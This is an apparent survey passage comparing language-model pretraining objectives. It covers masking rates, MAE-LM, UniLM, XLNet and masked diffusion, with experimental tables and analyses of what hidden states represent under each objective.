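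In ordinary masked prediction the two rates are the same, so the best choice is a compromise. Wettig and colleagues found that the best masking rate rose with network size: 15% for 51 million parameters, 20% for 124 million and 40% for 354 million. In the largest network, going from 15% to 40% raised MultiNLI accuracy from 84.2 to 84.5 and the SQuAD score from 88.0 to 89.8. These figures come from a short training schedule. With longer training, 15% and 40% gave similar results, so 40% may mainly help a large network learn faster. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested the masking rate again in 2025.

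The network learned something useful even with 80% of the tokens masked. Its perplexity on masked words was 1,141, compared with 17.7 when 15% were masked, so it could rarely guess the missing words. After fine-tuning, it reached 80.8 on MultiNLI, while a network without pretraining reached 61.5.

A higher masking rate also makes easy guesses rarer. In "[MASK] Kong", the missing word is obvious without the rest of the sentence. At a rate of 15%, both words of such a pair are targets 2% of the time, but at 40% this rises to 16%. Other researchers had obtained better results by masking whole phrases, but Wettig and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared when they compared each method at its own best rate.

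Another way to get more training out of each pass is to change the task. ELECTRA, a 2020 model related to Electric, uses a small masked model to fill in the blanks and trains the main network to predict whether each token is the original. The main network learns from all 512 positions. Wettig and colleagues estimate that by the end of training only about 7% of its input tokens differ from the original text, because the small model often restores the right word.

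### A symbol that never appears in use

Devlin and colleagues tested other proportions of masked, random and unchanged targets on MultiNLI and named entity recognition, to see how much the random and unchanged ones reduce the mismatch between pre-training and fine-tuning.

| What the input shows at targets | Names, frozen features | Names, fine-tuned | MultiNLI, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% [MASK], 10% random, 10% unchanged (BERT) | 94.9 | 95.4 | 84.2 |
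| 80% [MASK], 20% unchanged | 94.7 | 95.2 | 84.4 |
| 80% [MASK], 20% random | 94.6 | 95.2 | 84.1 |
| Only [MASK] | 94.0 | 94.9 | 84.3 |
| Only random tokens | 94.6 | 94.9 | 83.6 |

Replacing every selected token with [MASK] barely changed the MultiNLI score, but it lowered the named-entity recognition score by 0.9 points when the features were frozen. The network can adjust to intact text during fine-tuning, but not when its features are frozen. Wettig and colleagues later found that, with fine-tuning, the 80/10/10 rule did slightly worse than using only [MASK] on four of five tasks, and recommended dropping the rule. They did not test frozen features, where it had helped most.

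Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* that [MASK] has another drawback, which is that the network reserves part of its hidden states for it. They ran RoBERTa on the same 5 million tokens with and without masks and counted how many independent directions accounted for 90% of the variation in the hidden states. Intact text used fewer directions than masked text in almost every layer, and the gap was widest in the deeper layers.

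Meng and colleagues explain this by how the [MASK] vectors change across layers. These vectors start out identical except for position, but by the last layer they must differ enough to predict thousands of different words, so they spread into more directions from layer to layer. They prove that in some layer, real words don't use all of these directions. Their proof covers attention but not the feed-forward networks or residual connections, so the measurement on RoBERTa is stronger evidence.

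Their alternative, MAE-LM, removes the masked positions from the encoder's input. A small second network receives the encoder's output, adds a [MASK] at each missing position and predicts the words. They keep only the encoder after pretraining. MAE-LM averaged 86.1 on GLUE, compared with 85.2 for a RoBERTa trained in the same way. Its F1 score on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, was 84.1, compared with 81.5 for RoBERTa.

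| What the encoder receives at masked positions | Second network | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| [MASK] | none | 85.2 |
| [MASK] | receives the encoder's [MASK] states | 85.1 |
| [MASK] | starts again from a fresh [MASK] vector | 85.9 |
| random real words | none | 85.1 |
| nothing (MAE-LM) | adds a fresh [MASK] vector | 86.1 |

The third row helps separate the capacity argument from the mismatch argument. Here the encoder still receives [MASK] in training and never in use, so the mismatch remains. But its states at masked positions no longer have to hold the predictions, and most of the improvement still appears. Using random words instead of [MASK] brings no gain, perhaps because they make the context misleading.

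MAE-LM matched RoBERTa's final accuracy on MultiNLI after about 40% of its training time. But when the second network had six layers instead of four, the GLUE average fell to 84.8, below the average for ordinary masked prediction. Meng and colleagues suggest that a strong second network can solve the task by itself, which leaves the encoder with less to learn.

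## Objectives that change the visible context during training

Cloze, auto-regressive and masked prediction each use one rule for hiding words throughout training. Other objectives change the rule from one training example to the next. UniLM switches between attention masks, XLNet samples a new prediction order for each text, and masked diffusion samples a new masking rate.

### One network under several attention masks

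UniLM is a single transformer with one set of parameters. Dong and colleagues trained it with the bidirectional mask a third of the time, with a left-to-right mask a sixth of the time and with a right-to-left mask another sixth. For the remaining third they used a prefix mask, which divides the input into a prompt and a continuation. If "the bank" is the prompt and "raised its rates" the continuation, the grid is:

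```
            1 2 3 4 5
1 the       1 1 0 0 0
2 bank      1 1 0 0 0
3 raised    1 1 1 0 0
4 its       1 1 1 1 0
5 rates     1 1 1 1 1
```

The words of the prompt attend to one another in both directions, so the state at "the" can depend on "bank", which is impossible in GPT. Each word of the continuation attends to the whole prompt but, within the continuation, only to the left. No word of the prompt attends to the continuation, so "raised" cannot leak into a prompt state and from there into its own prediction. The grid is causal when the prompt is empty and bidirectional when the continuation is empty.

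All four objectives predict masked tokens, as BERT does. The program adds a vector to the input that identifies the objective to the network.

UniLM scored 83.4 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 81.8 for the larger BERT. However, UniLM started from that BERT's weights and trained for another 770,000 steps, so the extra training may explain the difference. The prefix mask was most useful for generating text when there were few training examples. With 10,000 pairs of news sentences and headlines, UniLM scored 30.6 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human-written headlines, while MASS, another pretrained model, scored 23.5. With 3.8 million pairs, the scores were 35.8 and 34.9.

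### Predicting words in a random order

The chain rule holds for any order of the tokens. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) uses this to give an auto-regressive model context from both sides. For each training text, it draws a random order and predicts each token from the tokens that precede it in that order. The tokens keep their original positions, and only the attention mask changes.

An ordinary transformer fails at this task because its hidden states don't encode which position to predict next. In GPT, the state at "the" always predicts position 2. In a random order that starts with "the", the next target may be "bank" at position 2 or "rates" at position 5. A state computed from "the" alone is identical in both cases, so the softmax gives the same probabilities for both positions.

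A model could instead predict each word from a state at that word's own position, as BERT does. That state must not contain the word, or the prediction is trivial. But once the model has predicted "bank", later predictions need a state at position 2 that does contain "bank". One state cannot do both, so XLNet computes two at every position.

The content state starts from the word's vector and attends to itself and to the words earlier in the order. The query state starts from a learned vector that is the same at every position, and attends only to the content states of the earlier words. Its attention scores depend on the distances between positions, which supply the location of the target. For the order "rates, the, bank, its, raised", the two streams contain:

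| Word, in prediction order | Words in the query state, which predicts it | Words in the content state, which later words use |
|---|---|---|
| rates | none | rates |
| the | rates | rates, the |
| bank | rates, the | rates, the, bank |
| its | rates, the, bank | rates, the, bank, its |
| raised | rates, the, bank, its | all five |

As with a causal mask, information only moves forward in the chosen order, so no leak occurs at any depth. XLNet can therefore build its keys and values from updated states, whereas the one-pass autoencoder of Shin and colleagues had to take them from the original word vectors.

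A query state resembles BERT's state at a [MASK], since both have a position but no word. But no other position attends to the query state, so the content states never contain a placeholder. *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* (2019) treats XLNet as masked prediction with random attention masks. For fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues discard the query stream and use the content stream as a normal transformer.

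### How much the random order contributed

Training XLNet to predict every token in an order converged slowly, so Yang and colleagues had it predict only about the last sixth. Each target then has at least about five-sixths of the text as context, close to BERT's 85%. XLNet still predicts its targets one after another, while BERT predicts them independently.

XLNet also used a different network from BERT, Transformer-XL, which can reuse states from the preceding stretch of text. Yang and colleagues trained masked prediction on that network too, which helps separate the effect of the objective from that of the network. All the models below have 12 layers and the same training text, and the scores are medians of five runs. RACE is a set of multiple-choice English exams.

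| Model | RACE | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 64.3 | 76.3 | 84.3 |
| Masked prediction on XLNet's network | 65.0 | 79.6 | 84.9 |
| XLNet with scattered targets | 66.0 | 80.6 | 85.5 |
| XLNet with targets in runs of up to five words | 66.7 | 81.0 | 85.6 |

XLNet scored 4.7 points higher than BERT on SQuAD 2.0. Its network accounts for 3.3 of those points, and the choice of adjacent targets for another 0.4. The prediction order added about one point on SQuAD 2.0 and RACE, and somewhat less on MultiNLI.

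### Masked diffusion

Diffusion models for images learn to remove noise step by step until a picture remains. Masked diffusion applies the idea to text, with [MASK] as the noise. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, define one training step as follows:

1. Draw a masking rate r at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
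2. Replace each token with [MASK] with probability r, independently of the others.
3. Predict the hidden tokens with a transformer that has bidirectional attention.
4. Add up the losses on the hidden tokens and divide by r.

Written as a formula, with x̃ for the masked text, the loss is

L(diffusion) = − E [ (1/r) Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃) ], summed over the masked positions i

where E is the average over all rates and all random choices of masked tokens. Suppose r is 0.4, the program hides "bank" and "rates", and the losses on them are 2.0 and 1.5. The step then contributes 3.5 / 0.4, or 8.75. A rate of 0.4 hides two of five tokens on average, so dividing by 0.4 scales the loss up to a full sentence. Without the division, steps with a high rate would count for more merely because they hide more tokens.

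To generate text, a program fills in masks over several passes, as Mask-Predict does for translations. It can choose the tokens to mask again at random or by which predictions are least confident (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*).

### Why the loss is an average over orders

The three-word text "banks raised rates" has 12 prediction tasks, and four of them have "banks" as the target. The table shows the weight of each of these four tasks in the diffusion loss. For example, at masking rate r, the chance that all three words are hidden is r³. The loss divides this by r, which leaves r². The task's weight is the average of r² over all rates from 0 to 1, which is 1/3.

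| Visible when the model predicts "banks" | Chance at rate r, divided by r | Average over all rates | Orders that give this context |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | r² | 1/3 | 2 of 6: "banks" comes first |
| raised | r(1 − r) | 1/6 | 1 of 6: raised, banks, rates |
| rates | r(1 − r) | 1/6 | 1 of 6: rates, banks, raised |
| raised, rates | (1 − r)² | 1/3 | 2 of 6: "banks" comes last |

The weights in the third column equal the shares in the fourth. The same is true for the other two words, so the diffusion loss is the total loss along an order, averaged over the six orders. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) prove this for texts of any length in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*.

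The match depends on the division by r. Without it, the four averages would be 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, so predicting "banks" with no other words visible would make up half of the total instead of a third.

Masked diffusion gives the same total weight to every number of hidden tokens, from 1 to n in a text of n tokens. BERT uses a fixed rate, which gives about 77 targets in a sequence of 512 tokens. Cloze prediction is the case where one token is hidden. Masked diffusion also includes the tasks of auto-regressive prediction, in which the entire ending of a text is hidden, but random masking rarely produces them in a long text.

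Covering the high rates also counters the mode blindness that Cai and Shi described.

### Why it bounds the probability of the text

By the chain rule, multiplying the token predictions made in any one order gives a proper probability for the whole text. A trained network's predictions are inconsistent with one another, so different orders give different probabilities for the same text.

Suppose a program writes texts by picking one of the six orders at random and filling in one token at a time. If three orders give "banks raised rates" a probability of 0.02 and the other three give it 0.005, the program writes the text with the average probability, 0.0125. Minus the logarithm of that is 4.38. The diffusion loss averages the logarithms instead:

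(3.91 + 5.30) / 2 = 4.61

The average loss over all prediction orders is never lower than the loss computed from the average probability, because the negative logarithm is convex. The diffusion loss is therefore an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the text, and equals it only if every order gives the text the same probability. GPT can compute its negative log-probability exactly. Published perplexities for diffusion models usually come from the bound, so they may be somewhat higher than the models' true perplexities.

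The bound applies to this particular way of generating text. A program that fills several blanks at once, or chooses the order based on the network's confidence, generates texts with different probabilities.

### Some orders are harder to learn

An ideal predictor has the same total loss in every order, because its losses in any order add up to the same entropy. Any difference between orders in a trained network therefore comes from learning. Kim and colleagues found that one masked diffusion model had a loss of 3.171 from left to right, 3.212 in orders close to that and 3.245 in random orders, even though training had not favoured left-to-right order.

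They also trained separate causal transformers, each on text reordered by one fixed permutation. With the same amount of computation, a random permutation gave worse predictions than reading order, and permutations closer to reading order did better. The masked diffusion model, which has to learn every order, was not much worse than a transformer trained on a single random one. Most of its disadvantage on text therefore seems to come from the difficulty of the unusual orders rather than from having to learn many of them.

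Arithmetic has extreme cases of the same asymmetry. If a text gives two large prime numbers and then their product, predicting the product is easy, but there is no known fast way to predict the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. Kim and colleagues construct less contrived examples, in which some tokens are random and each of the others is a simple function of a few of the random ones. Assuming a conjecture from statistical physics, they prove that randomly masking such texts often produces tasks that no efficient algorithm can solve, while auto-regressive prediction in the right order avoids these tasks.

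### Choosing the order during generation

Learning many orders is useful when the best order differs from one text to the next. In a Sudoku, the puzzle determines which cells can be filled in first. Kim and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on Sudokus and changed only the rule for choosing the next cell.

| Model | Order of filling | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-regressive, 42 million parameters | fixed | 9.7% |
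| Auto-regressive, 42 million parameters, trained with a suitable order for each puzzle | learned | 87.2% |
| Masked diffusion, 6 million parameters | random | 6.9% |
| The same diffusion model | highest probability first | 18.5% |
| The same diffusion model | largest margin first | 89.5% |

The margin is the difference in probability between the two most likely digits for a cell. Suppose one cell has probabilities of 0.50 for a 3 and 0.49 for a 7, and another has 0.45 for a 5 and at most 0.10 for any other digit. Choosing by highest probability fills the first cell, even though a 3 and a 7 are almost equally likely there, while choosing by margin fills the second.

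On harder puzzles, which need solving strategies absent from the training set, the diffusion model solved 49.9% and the auto-regressive model with the suitable orders solved 32.6%. On ordinary text, the flexible order also lowered the perplexity that a larger language model assigned to the generated samples, without making them less varied. But Kim and colleagues leave for future work the task of finding uses beyond logic puzzles where this flexibility lets diffusion match or beat auto-regressive models.

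### Comparisons on ordinary text

LM1B is a collection of about a billion words of English, mostly news. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (Karami and Ghodsi, 2026) lists perplexities on it for several models about the size of the smallest GPT-2.

| Model | Order of prediction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | left to right | 22.83 |
| MDLM, a masked diffusion model | random | 31.78 |
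| Block diffusion, blocks of 16 tokens | left to right by block, random inside | 30.60 |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 4 tokens | left to right by block, random inside | 28.23 |
| ARMD, 300,000 steps | mostly left to right | 23.64 |
| ARMD, 1 million steps | mostly left to right | 22.36 |

Block diffusion generates text one block at a time and uses masked diffusion within each block. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) notes that when each block is a single token, this is the same as auto-regressive prediction. Perplexity falls as the generation order gets closer to left-to-right, which is consistent with the results of Kim and colleagues. The perplexities reported for diffusion are upper bounds, so part of the gap between diffusion and auto-regressive models may be due to loose bounds.

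In their own model, ARMD, Karami and Ghodsi sort the tokens by when generation would reveal them and apply a causal mask in that order, with two streams as in XLNet. One pass then scores every token, while ordinary masked diffusion scores about half on average. The second stream, which they used in half the layers, makes each training step take 1.22 times as long as in a standard auto-regressive model.

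ARMD's result is weak evidence that learning many orders helps. On LM1B, it trained only in reading order for the first 100,000 steps, and later shuffled at most 8 of the 128 tokens in a sequence. The Transformer's figure also comes from earlier work, so the half-point lead may reflect differences in training.

The evidence for ARMD is stronger on speed. A version trained on web pages, and then trained further to write in parallel, generated several distant parts of a text at once, so the tokens it chose together depended little on one another. Writing four tokens at a time cut the time per text from 3.51 seconds to 0.93 and raised the perplexity of the samples only from 36.5 to 39.4.

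Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained an auto-regressive model and a masked diffusion model on the same 50 million tokens of TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Both models had 12 layers and trained for 20,000 steps, or about six and a half passes over the text, on the same type of chip. Their speeds were nearly equal, at 50,620 tokens per second for the auto-regressive model and 48,343 for the diffusion model.

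| Training step | Auto-regressive validation loss | Diffusion validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.660 | 3.952 |
| 10,000 | 1.665 | 3.509 |
| 14,000 | 1.589 | 3.491 |
| 20,000 | 1.622 | 3.412 |

The auto-regressive model's validation loss, measured on text kept out of training, was lowest at step 14,000 and then rose, a sign that the model had begun to memorize its training stories. The diffusion model's validation loss was still falling at the end of training. The columns can't be compared because the tasks differ. Vicentino's diffusion loss is also not divided by the masking rate, so it is not a bound on the probability of the text.

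Among 1,000 samples from each model, the first five words were unique in 3.3% of the auto-regressive samples and 93.4% of the diffusion samples. "Once" was the first word in 99.8% of the auto-regressive samples. Beyond the opening, the two sets were about equally varied, with 27.5% of word pairs distinct in the auto-regressive samples and 29.7% in the diffusion samples.

Vicentino attributes the difference in openings to the freedom to write the middle of a story before its beginning. But the diffusion model may have learned to write stretches that start in the middle of one story and run into the next. One of the diffusion samples Vicentino prints starts with the end of a conversation and then goes on to "Once upon a time". Many TinyStories begin with this phrase, so a model that rarely opens with it is not necessarily closer to its training text.

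The samplers also differed. The auto-regressive model drew only from the most probable words, while the diffusion model started at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, and penalized repetition. The diffusion model also had 31.6% more parameters, and Vicentino trained each model only once. The experiment therefore gives better evidence about overfitting than about diversity, though the larger network could have caused the difference in overfitting.

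### Training repeatedly on scarce text

When new text is plentiful, learning to predict tokens in many orders is an inefficient use of computation. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite earlier estimates that masked diffusion can need up to 16 times as much computation as auto-regressive training to reach the same loss when each token appears only once. They suggest that auto-regressive training needs less because the model practises the same kind of prediction at every step and gets a training signal from every token.

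They then asked what happens when the text runs out. They trained 100 models of each kind, with between 7 million and 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text, repeating the same text up to 800 times. For 100 million tokens the results were:

| | Auto-regressive | Masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after one pass, at the recommended model size | 7.07 | 10.65 |
| Lowest loss in any run | 3.71 | 3.55 |
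| Passes needed for the lowest loss | 50 | 500 |

After one pass over the training text, the diffusion model had learned almost nothing. Its loss was close to 10.8, the loss from guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. After enough passes, it overtook the auto-regressive models, which had begun to overfit. Repeated text was nearly as good as new text for about 4 passes in auto-regressive training and about 100 in diffusion training.

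In the fitted formula, the computation diffusion needs to catch up with auto-regressive models rises with the amount of text to the power 2.17, so twice as much text requires 4.5 times as much computation. The formula is based on at most 100 million tokens, far fewer than current models train on. One larger run, with 500 million tokens and 2.3 billion parameters, fit the pattern. The diffusion model scored 79.1 on a set of science questions, against 67.8 for the best auto-regressive model, and was ahead on seven of nine tasks.

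Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the advantage to the variety of token orders. An auto-regressive model trained on 16 different orders of the same text reached a loss close to that of diffusion after 100 passes. Hiding random input tokens or randomly dropping attention weights, without changing the order, did not stop the overfitting.

Gao and colleagues disagree. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens and averaged each model's accuracy on six tasks. They protected some of the auto-regressive models more strongly against overfitting, with either a larger weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) or dropout (which sets random values inside the network to zero during training).

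| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Auto-regressive | 46.83 |
| Auto-regressive, with randomly masked input | 47.98 |
| Masked diffusion | 48.08 |
| Auto-regressive, with weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 49.95 |
| Auto-regressive, with 10% dropout in the feed-forward networks | 51.30 |

The model in the second row always predicts the next token from the tokens to its left, yet it gains nearly as much as diffusion does. The benefit therefore does not require training on many prediction orders. Both methods keep changing the context around each word, which may be why memorizing is harder. It is unclear why random masking helped here and not in the earlier experiment, though Gao and colleagues masked a new, randomly drawn share of each text and had 30 times as much text.

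The last two rows weaken the case for diffusion more directly. Prabhudesai and colleagues' auto-regressive models were probably weaker than they needed to be, because all the models in that study used a weight decay of 0.1, which did not prevent overfitting in Gao and colleagues' test. But Gao and colleagues used dropout and the larger weight decay only on auto-regressive models, and a diffusion model might have benefited from them too.

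*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that auto-regressive models trained with masked input often do worse than ordinary ones in the first passes over the data and need longer training to recover. When there is enough text to train in a single pass, these methods have little overfitting to prevent.

### Turning auto-regressive models into diffusion models

A model can avoid much of this disadvantage by learning left-to-right prediction first. *PreDiff-LM* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from the weights of a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 and trained it to predict masked tokens. It tested two attention masks. One was bidirectional everywhere. The other kept the prompt causal and allowed bidirectional attention only within the continuation, the reverse of UniLM's prefix mask.

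Perplexity was 28.7 with the causal-prompt mask and 34.1 with the fully bidirectional mask. Yao and colleagues argue that the original weights work best on the prompt under the mask they were trained with. The result would then be specific to converted models, and they leave open whether a causal prompt helps a network trained from scratch. The converted model still did worse than the same GPT-2 with ordinary left-to-right fine-tuning on the same text, which reached 18.9. The gap was smaller in larger networks, falling from 14.1 points at the smallest size to 2.0 at 783 million parameters.

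Much larger conversions followed in 2026. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes a diffusion model made from Google's Gemma 4. The diffusion model has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them at a time. The conversion took less than 10% as many training tokens as the original model. DiffusionGemma refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel, finalizes about 20 tokens per pass on average, and writes roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single chip.

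*Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Mardani, 2026) also starts from auto-regressive weights, but replaces [MASK] with random noise added to the token vectors. The resulting models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, performed about as well as masked diffusion and auto-regressive models on standard mathematics and programming tests.

The main attraction of these models is speed, but modern language models are still mostly auto-regressive, according to *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026). A single network can generate text both ways. DiffusionGemma, for example, can also write one token at a time from left to right, with only a minor loss of quality.

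## How the visible context shapes what the model represents inside

An auto-regressive model uses its top state at "bank" to predict "raised", while a masked model uses it to predict "bank". Training should therefore put different information in the two states, even if the networks are otherwise identical. Many studies compare released models such as BERT and GPT-2, but these also differ in size and training text, so the objective may not explain the differences found. A few researchers have trained networks of the same design on the same text and changed only the objective, which gives much better evidence.

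### One transformer trained in three ways

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained three six-layer transformers on the same 5.8 million sentences of English news text, starting from the same random parameters. One learned auto-regressive prediction, one learned masked prediction, and the third was trained as the encoder of a translation system, which read a whole English sentence and passed its states to a decoder that wrote German. The amount of training was not equal, because the masked network trained for 1 million steps and the others trained until they stopped improving. Repeating the experiment with other random parameters and with a French dataset gave the same patterns.

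The first question was how much the state at a position still reveals about the word there. Mutual information measures this as a drop in uncertainty:

I(word; state) = H(word) − H(word | state)

Computing it requires counting how often each state occurs with each word, but a state is a list of 512 numbers and almost never occurs twice. Voita and colleagues therefore collected the states of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters of nearby vectors, and replaced each state with the number of its cluster. They did this separately for every layer.

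Suppose the text contains only the words "is" and "was", equally often, so H(word) is ln 2, or 0.69. The table shows the result for three kinds of clusters.

| Each cluster contains | Uncertainty left | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| only one of the words | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% one word, 10% the other | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| half of each | 0.69 | 0 |

The method detects only differences large enough to move a state into another cluster. If the states of "is" and "was" differ slightly but consistently, the next layer may be able to tell them apart even though they fall in the same clusters. A low value therefore means that the word's identity is no longer prominent in the state, though the state may still contain it.

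### How the current word fades and returns

In the auto-regressive network, information about the current word fell from layer to layer. It fell much less in the translation encoder, probably because the decoder needs that information to translate the word. In the masked network, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these two stages context encoding and token reconstruction.

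Voita and colleagues explain the recovery by suggesting that a position can lose information about its word and get it back from other positions. This is possible as long as the layer below has not lost the information from all positions taken together, since no layer can restore what is completely lost. The top layers may also amplify a faint trace of the word that the clusters did not capture.

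On intact text, the masked network's input and target are the same word, so the measurement cannot separate remembering the input from predicting the target. Voita and colleagues therefore looked at positions where training had replaced the input word with a random one. If "apple" replaces "bank" in the input, information about "apple" decreases from layer to layer while information about "bank" increases. In the auto-regressive network, information about the current word likewise decreases while information about the next word increases, but the two changes overlap more.

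A second method gave nearly the same curves for the current word. For each of 100 words, Voita and colleagues mixed 1,000 of its states with 9,000 states of similar words, such as "are" and "was" for "is", and counted how many of each state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. They also used nearest neighbours to track the surrounding words. In the auto-regressive network, the previous word became less important towards the top layer and the next word more important. In the masked network, the importance of both adjacent words peaked at the second layer.

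Grammatical information changes in a similar way. Voita and colleagues labelled each word with a tag describing how it combines with the words to its left and right. Across the layers of the auto-regressive network, the hidden states first gained information about the left half of the tag, then lost it as they gained information about the right half.

Changing the objective changed the states far more than changing the random starting parameters did. The masked network's states were closer to those of the translation encoder than to those of the auto-regressive network. Voita and colleagues give two possible reasons: the masked network and the translation encoder both have access to the whole sentence, and both have to produce the current word or its translation. The experiment cannot separate these reasons, because the auto-regressive network differs in both respects. A network that predicts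 a masked word only from the words to its left, as in one of UniLM's objectives, would help to separate them.

One difference depended on damaged input rather than on direction. To measure a word's influence, Voita and colleagues blocked all attention to it in one layer and recorded how much the other states changed. Rare words had an extreme influence in every layer of the auto-regressive network and in the first layer of the translation encoder, but not in the lower layers of the masked network. They suspected that masked prediction discourages reliance on single words, since any input word may be wrong. When they retrained the other two networks with 10% of the input words replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared.

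### Why masked prediction might transfer better

These results led Voita and colleagues to conjecture that masked prediction had worked better for pretraining because of what the top layer represents. By that layer, an auto-regressive network has discarded much of what it held about the current word and the words before it, and it cannot represent the following words well because it has no access to them. A masked network has access to the words on both sides and ends with a clear representation of the current word.

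They did not test whether this explains performance on other tasks. To support the conjecture, they cite Blevins and colleagues, who used the layers of LSTM networks to label phrases. In an auto-regressive network the labels improved up to a certain layer and then got worse, while in a translation encoder they improved all the way to the top. But the masked network also loses grammatical information in its upper layers, so some loss occurs under both objectives. The conjecture also concerns mainly the top layer. If it were the whole explanation, using features from a middle layer of an auto-regressive network should remove much of the disadvantage, and fine-tuning could recover information that the lower layers still hold.

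### Released models only partly fit

Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, examined the released GPT, BERT and ELMo models using five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". They trained a small classifier to predict a property of one word from the frozen hidden state at another, such as predicting from the state at "questioned" whether the subject is singular or plural. For each property, they used 4,000 sentences for training and 1,000 for testing.

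GPT's top state at the object, "judge" in the example, revealed more about the subject than about the object, which is consistent with information about the current word fading. But the classifiers could recover the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly from GPT's states at all the later words, so these facts about the past were still represented, contrary to the conjecture's assumption that the past is poorly represented. The results may differ because a trained classifier can find a small, consistent difference that clusters and nearest neighbours miss. They may also differ because a subject's number and animacy help to predict what comes next, while the exact identity of the previous word often does not.

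BERT and ELMo were more selective. BERT's states at words other than the subject revealed the subject's gender only about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Overall, BERT and ELMo resembled each other more than either resembled GPT, although BERT and GPT are both transformers. This suggests that access to context on both sides matters more than the type of network, but Klafka and Ettinger say they cannot draw strong causal conclusions from three models that differ in several ways.

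Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared hidden states in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In GPT-2's top layer, even two random words have a similarity of almost 1, so Ethayarajh subtracted the average for random words from every result. After this correction, the similarity between one word's states in different sentences was close to 0 in GPT-2's top layer, as one would expect if the state mostly describes the next word.

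The states of words in the same sentence grew more alike towards the top of ELMo and less alike towards the top of BERT, while in GPT-2 they were about as similar as those of random words. ELMo's and BERT's states both draw on the whole sentence, so the visible context alone cannot explain the difference between them. Ethayarajh does not identify the cause.

### Exact words as targets

Rebuilding the current word in the top layers of a masked network may have a drawback. Boukhari (2026) argues in *Predict and Reconstruct* that masked prediction ties hidden states to the surface wording of a text, because the network has to predict the exact missing word. If the text had "film", "movie" counts as wrong, although the meaning is nearly the same.

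To test this, Boukhari trained two encoders of the same design on English Wikipedia. One learned only by masked prediction, while the other also learned to predict hidden states at the masked positions. A slowly updated copy of this second encoder read the full text and produced the target states. A learned weight balanced the two tasks.

Boukhari then froze both encoders, combined each sentence's states into one vector, and trained a simple classifier to predict the sentence's most frequent token from that vector. A high score means the vector preserves much of the wording.

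| Source of the sentences | Masked prediction only | With state prediction added |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 75.4% | 66.3% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 67.8% | 61.6% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 74.0% | 68.5% |
| Grammar judgments (CoLA) | 87.0% | 81.3% |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 65.4% | 59.2% |

The gap depends on how the states are combined. The table weights them by attention. With a plain average, Boukhari's figures imply a gap of only 1 to 4 points on the four datasets where it can be calculated.

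Less information about wording did not consistently improve task results. With frozen features, the encoder trained only on masked prediction scored slightly higher on film reviews (68.7% against 67.6%) and entailment (51.4% against 50.8%), but lower on paraphrases (59.8 against 63.1 F1). Both encoders were weak and had made only three passes over the text, so longer training might change these results.

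The experiment included no auto-regressive model, so it also cannot show that masked prediction preserves more wording than auto-regressive prediction does. GPT must also predict exact words, but its target is the next word, so training should put less pressure on it to preserve the current one.

### Attention in both directions and in one

The objective also leaves a trace in the parameters that control attention. The query at position i is the state xᵢ multiplied by a matrix of parameters, W_q, and the key at position j is the state xⱼ multiplied by another matrix, W_k. The attention score depends only on the product of the two matrices:

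score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ, where W = W_q W_kᵀ

A matrix is symmetric if swapping its rows and columns leaves it unchanged. If W is symmetric, the attention score from "bank" to "rates" equals the score from "rates" to "bank". The attention weights can still differ, because the softmax normalizes the scores at each position separately.

In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) derive how training changes W. When position i attends to position j, a training step adds β(i, j) xᵢxⱼᵀ to the matrix W. Here xᵢxⱼᵀ is a table of every entry of xᵢ times every entry of xⱼ, and β(i, j) is a number that depends on how attention to j affects the error in the prediction at i.

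Let the state at "bank" be (1, 2), the state at "rates" be (2, 0), and both values of β be 1. The changes to W are:

```
"rates" attends       "bank" attends        Both
to "bank"             to "rates"            together
2 4                   2 0                   4 4
0 0                   4 0                   4 0
```

A causal mask allows only the first change, which is not symmetric. Bidirectional attention allows both, and their sum is symmetric if the two values of β are about equal, as Saponati and colleagues assume. Bayes' rule gives this assumption some support. If seeing "rates" makes "bank" three times as likely, then seeing "bank" makes "rates" three times as likely.

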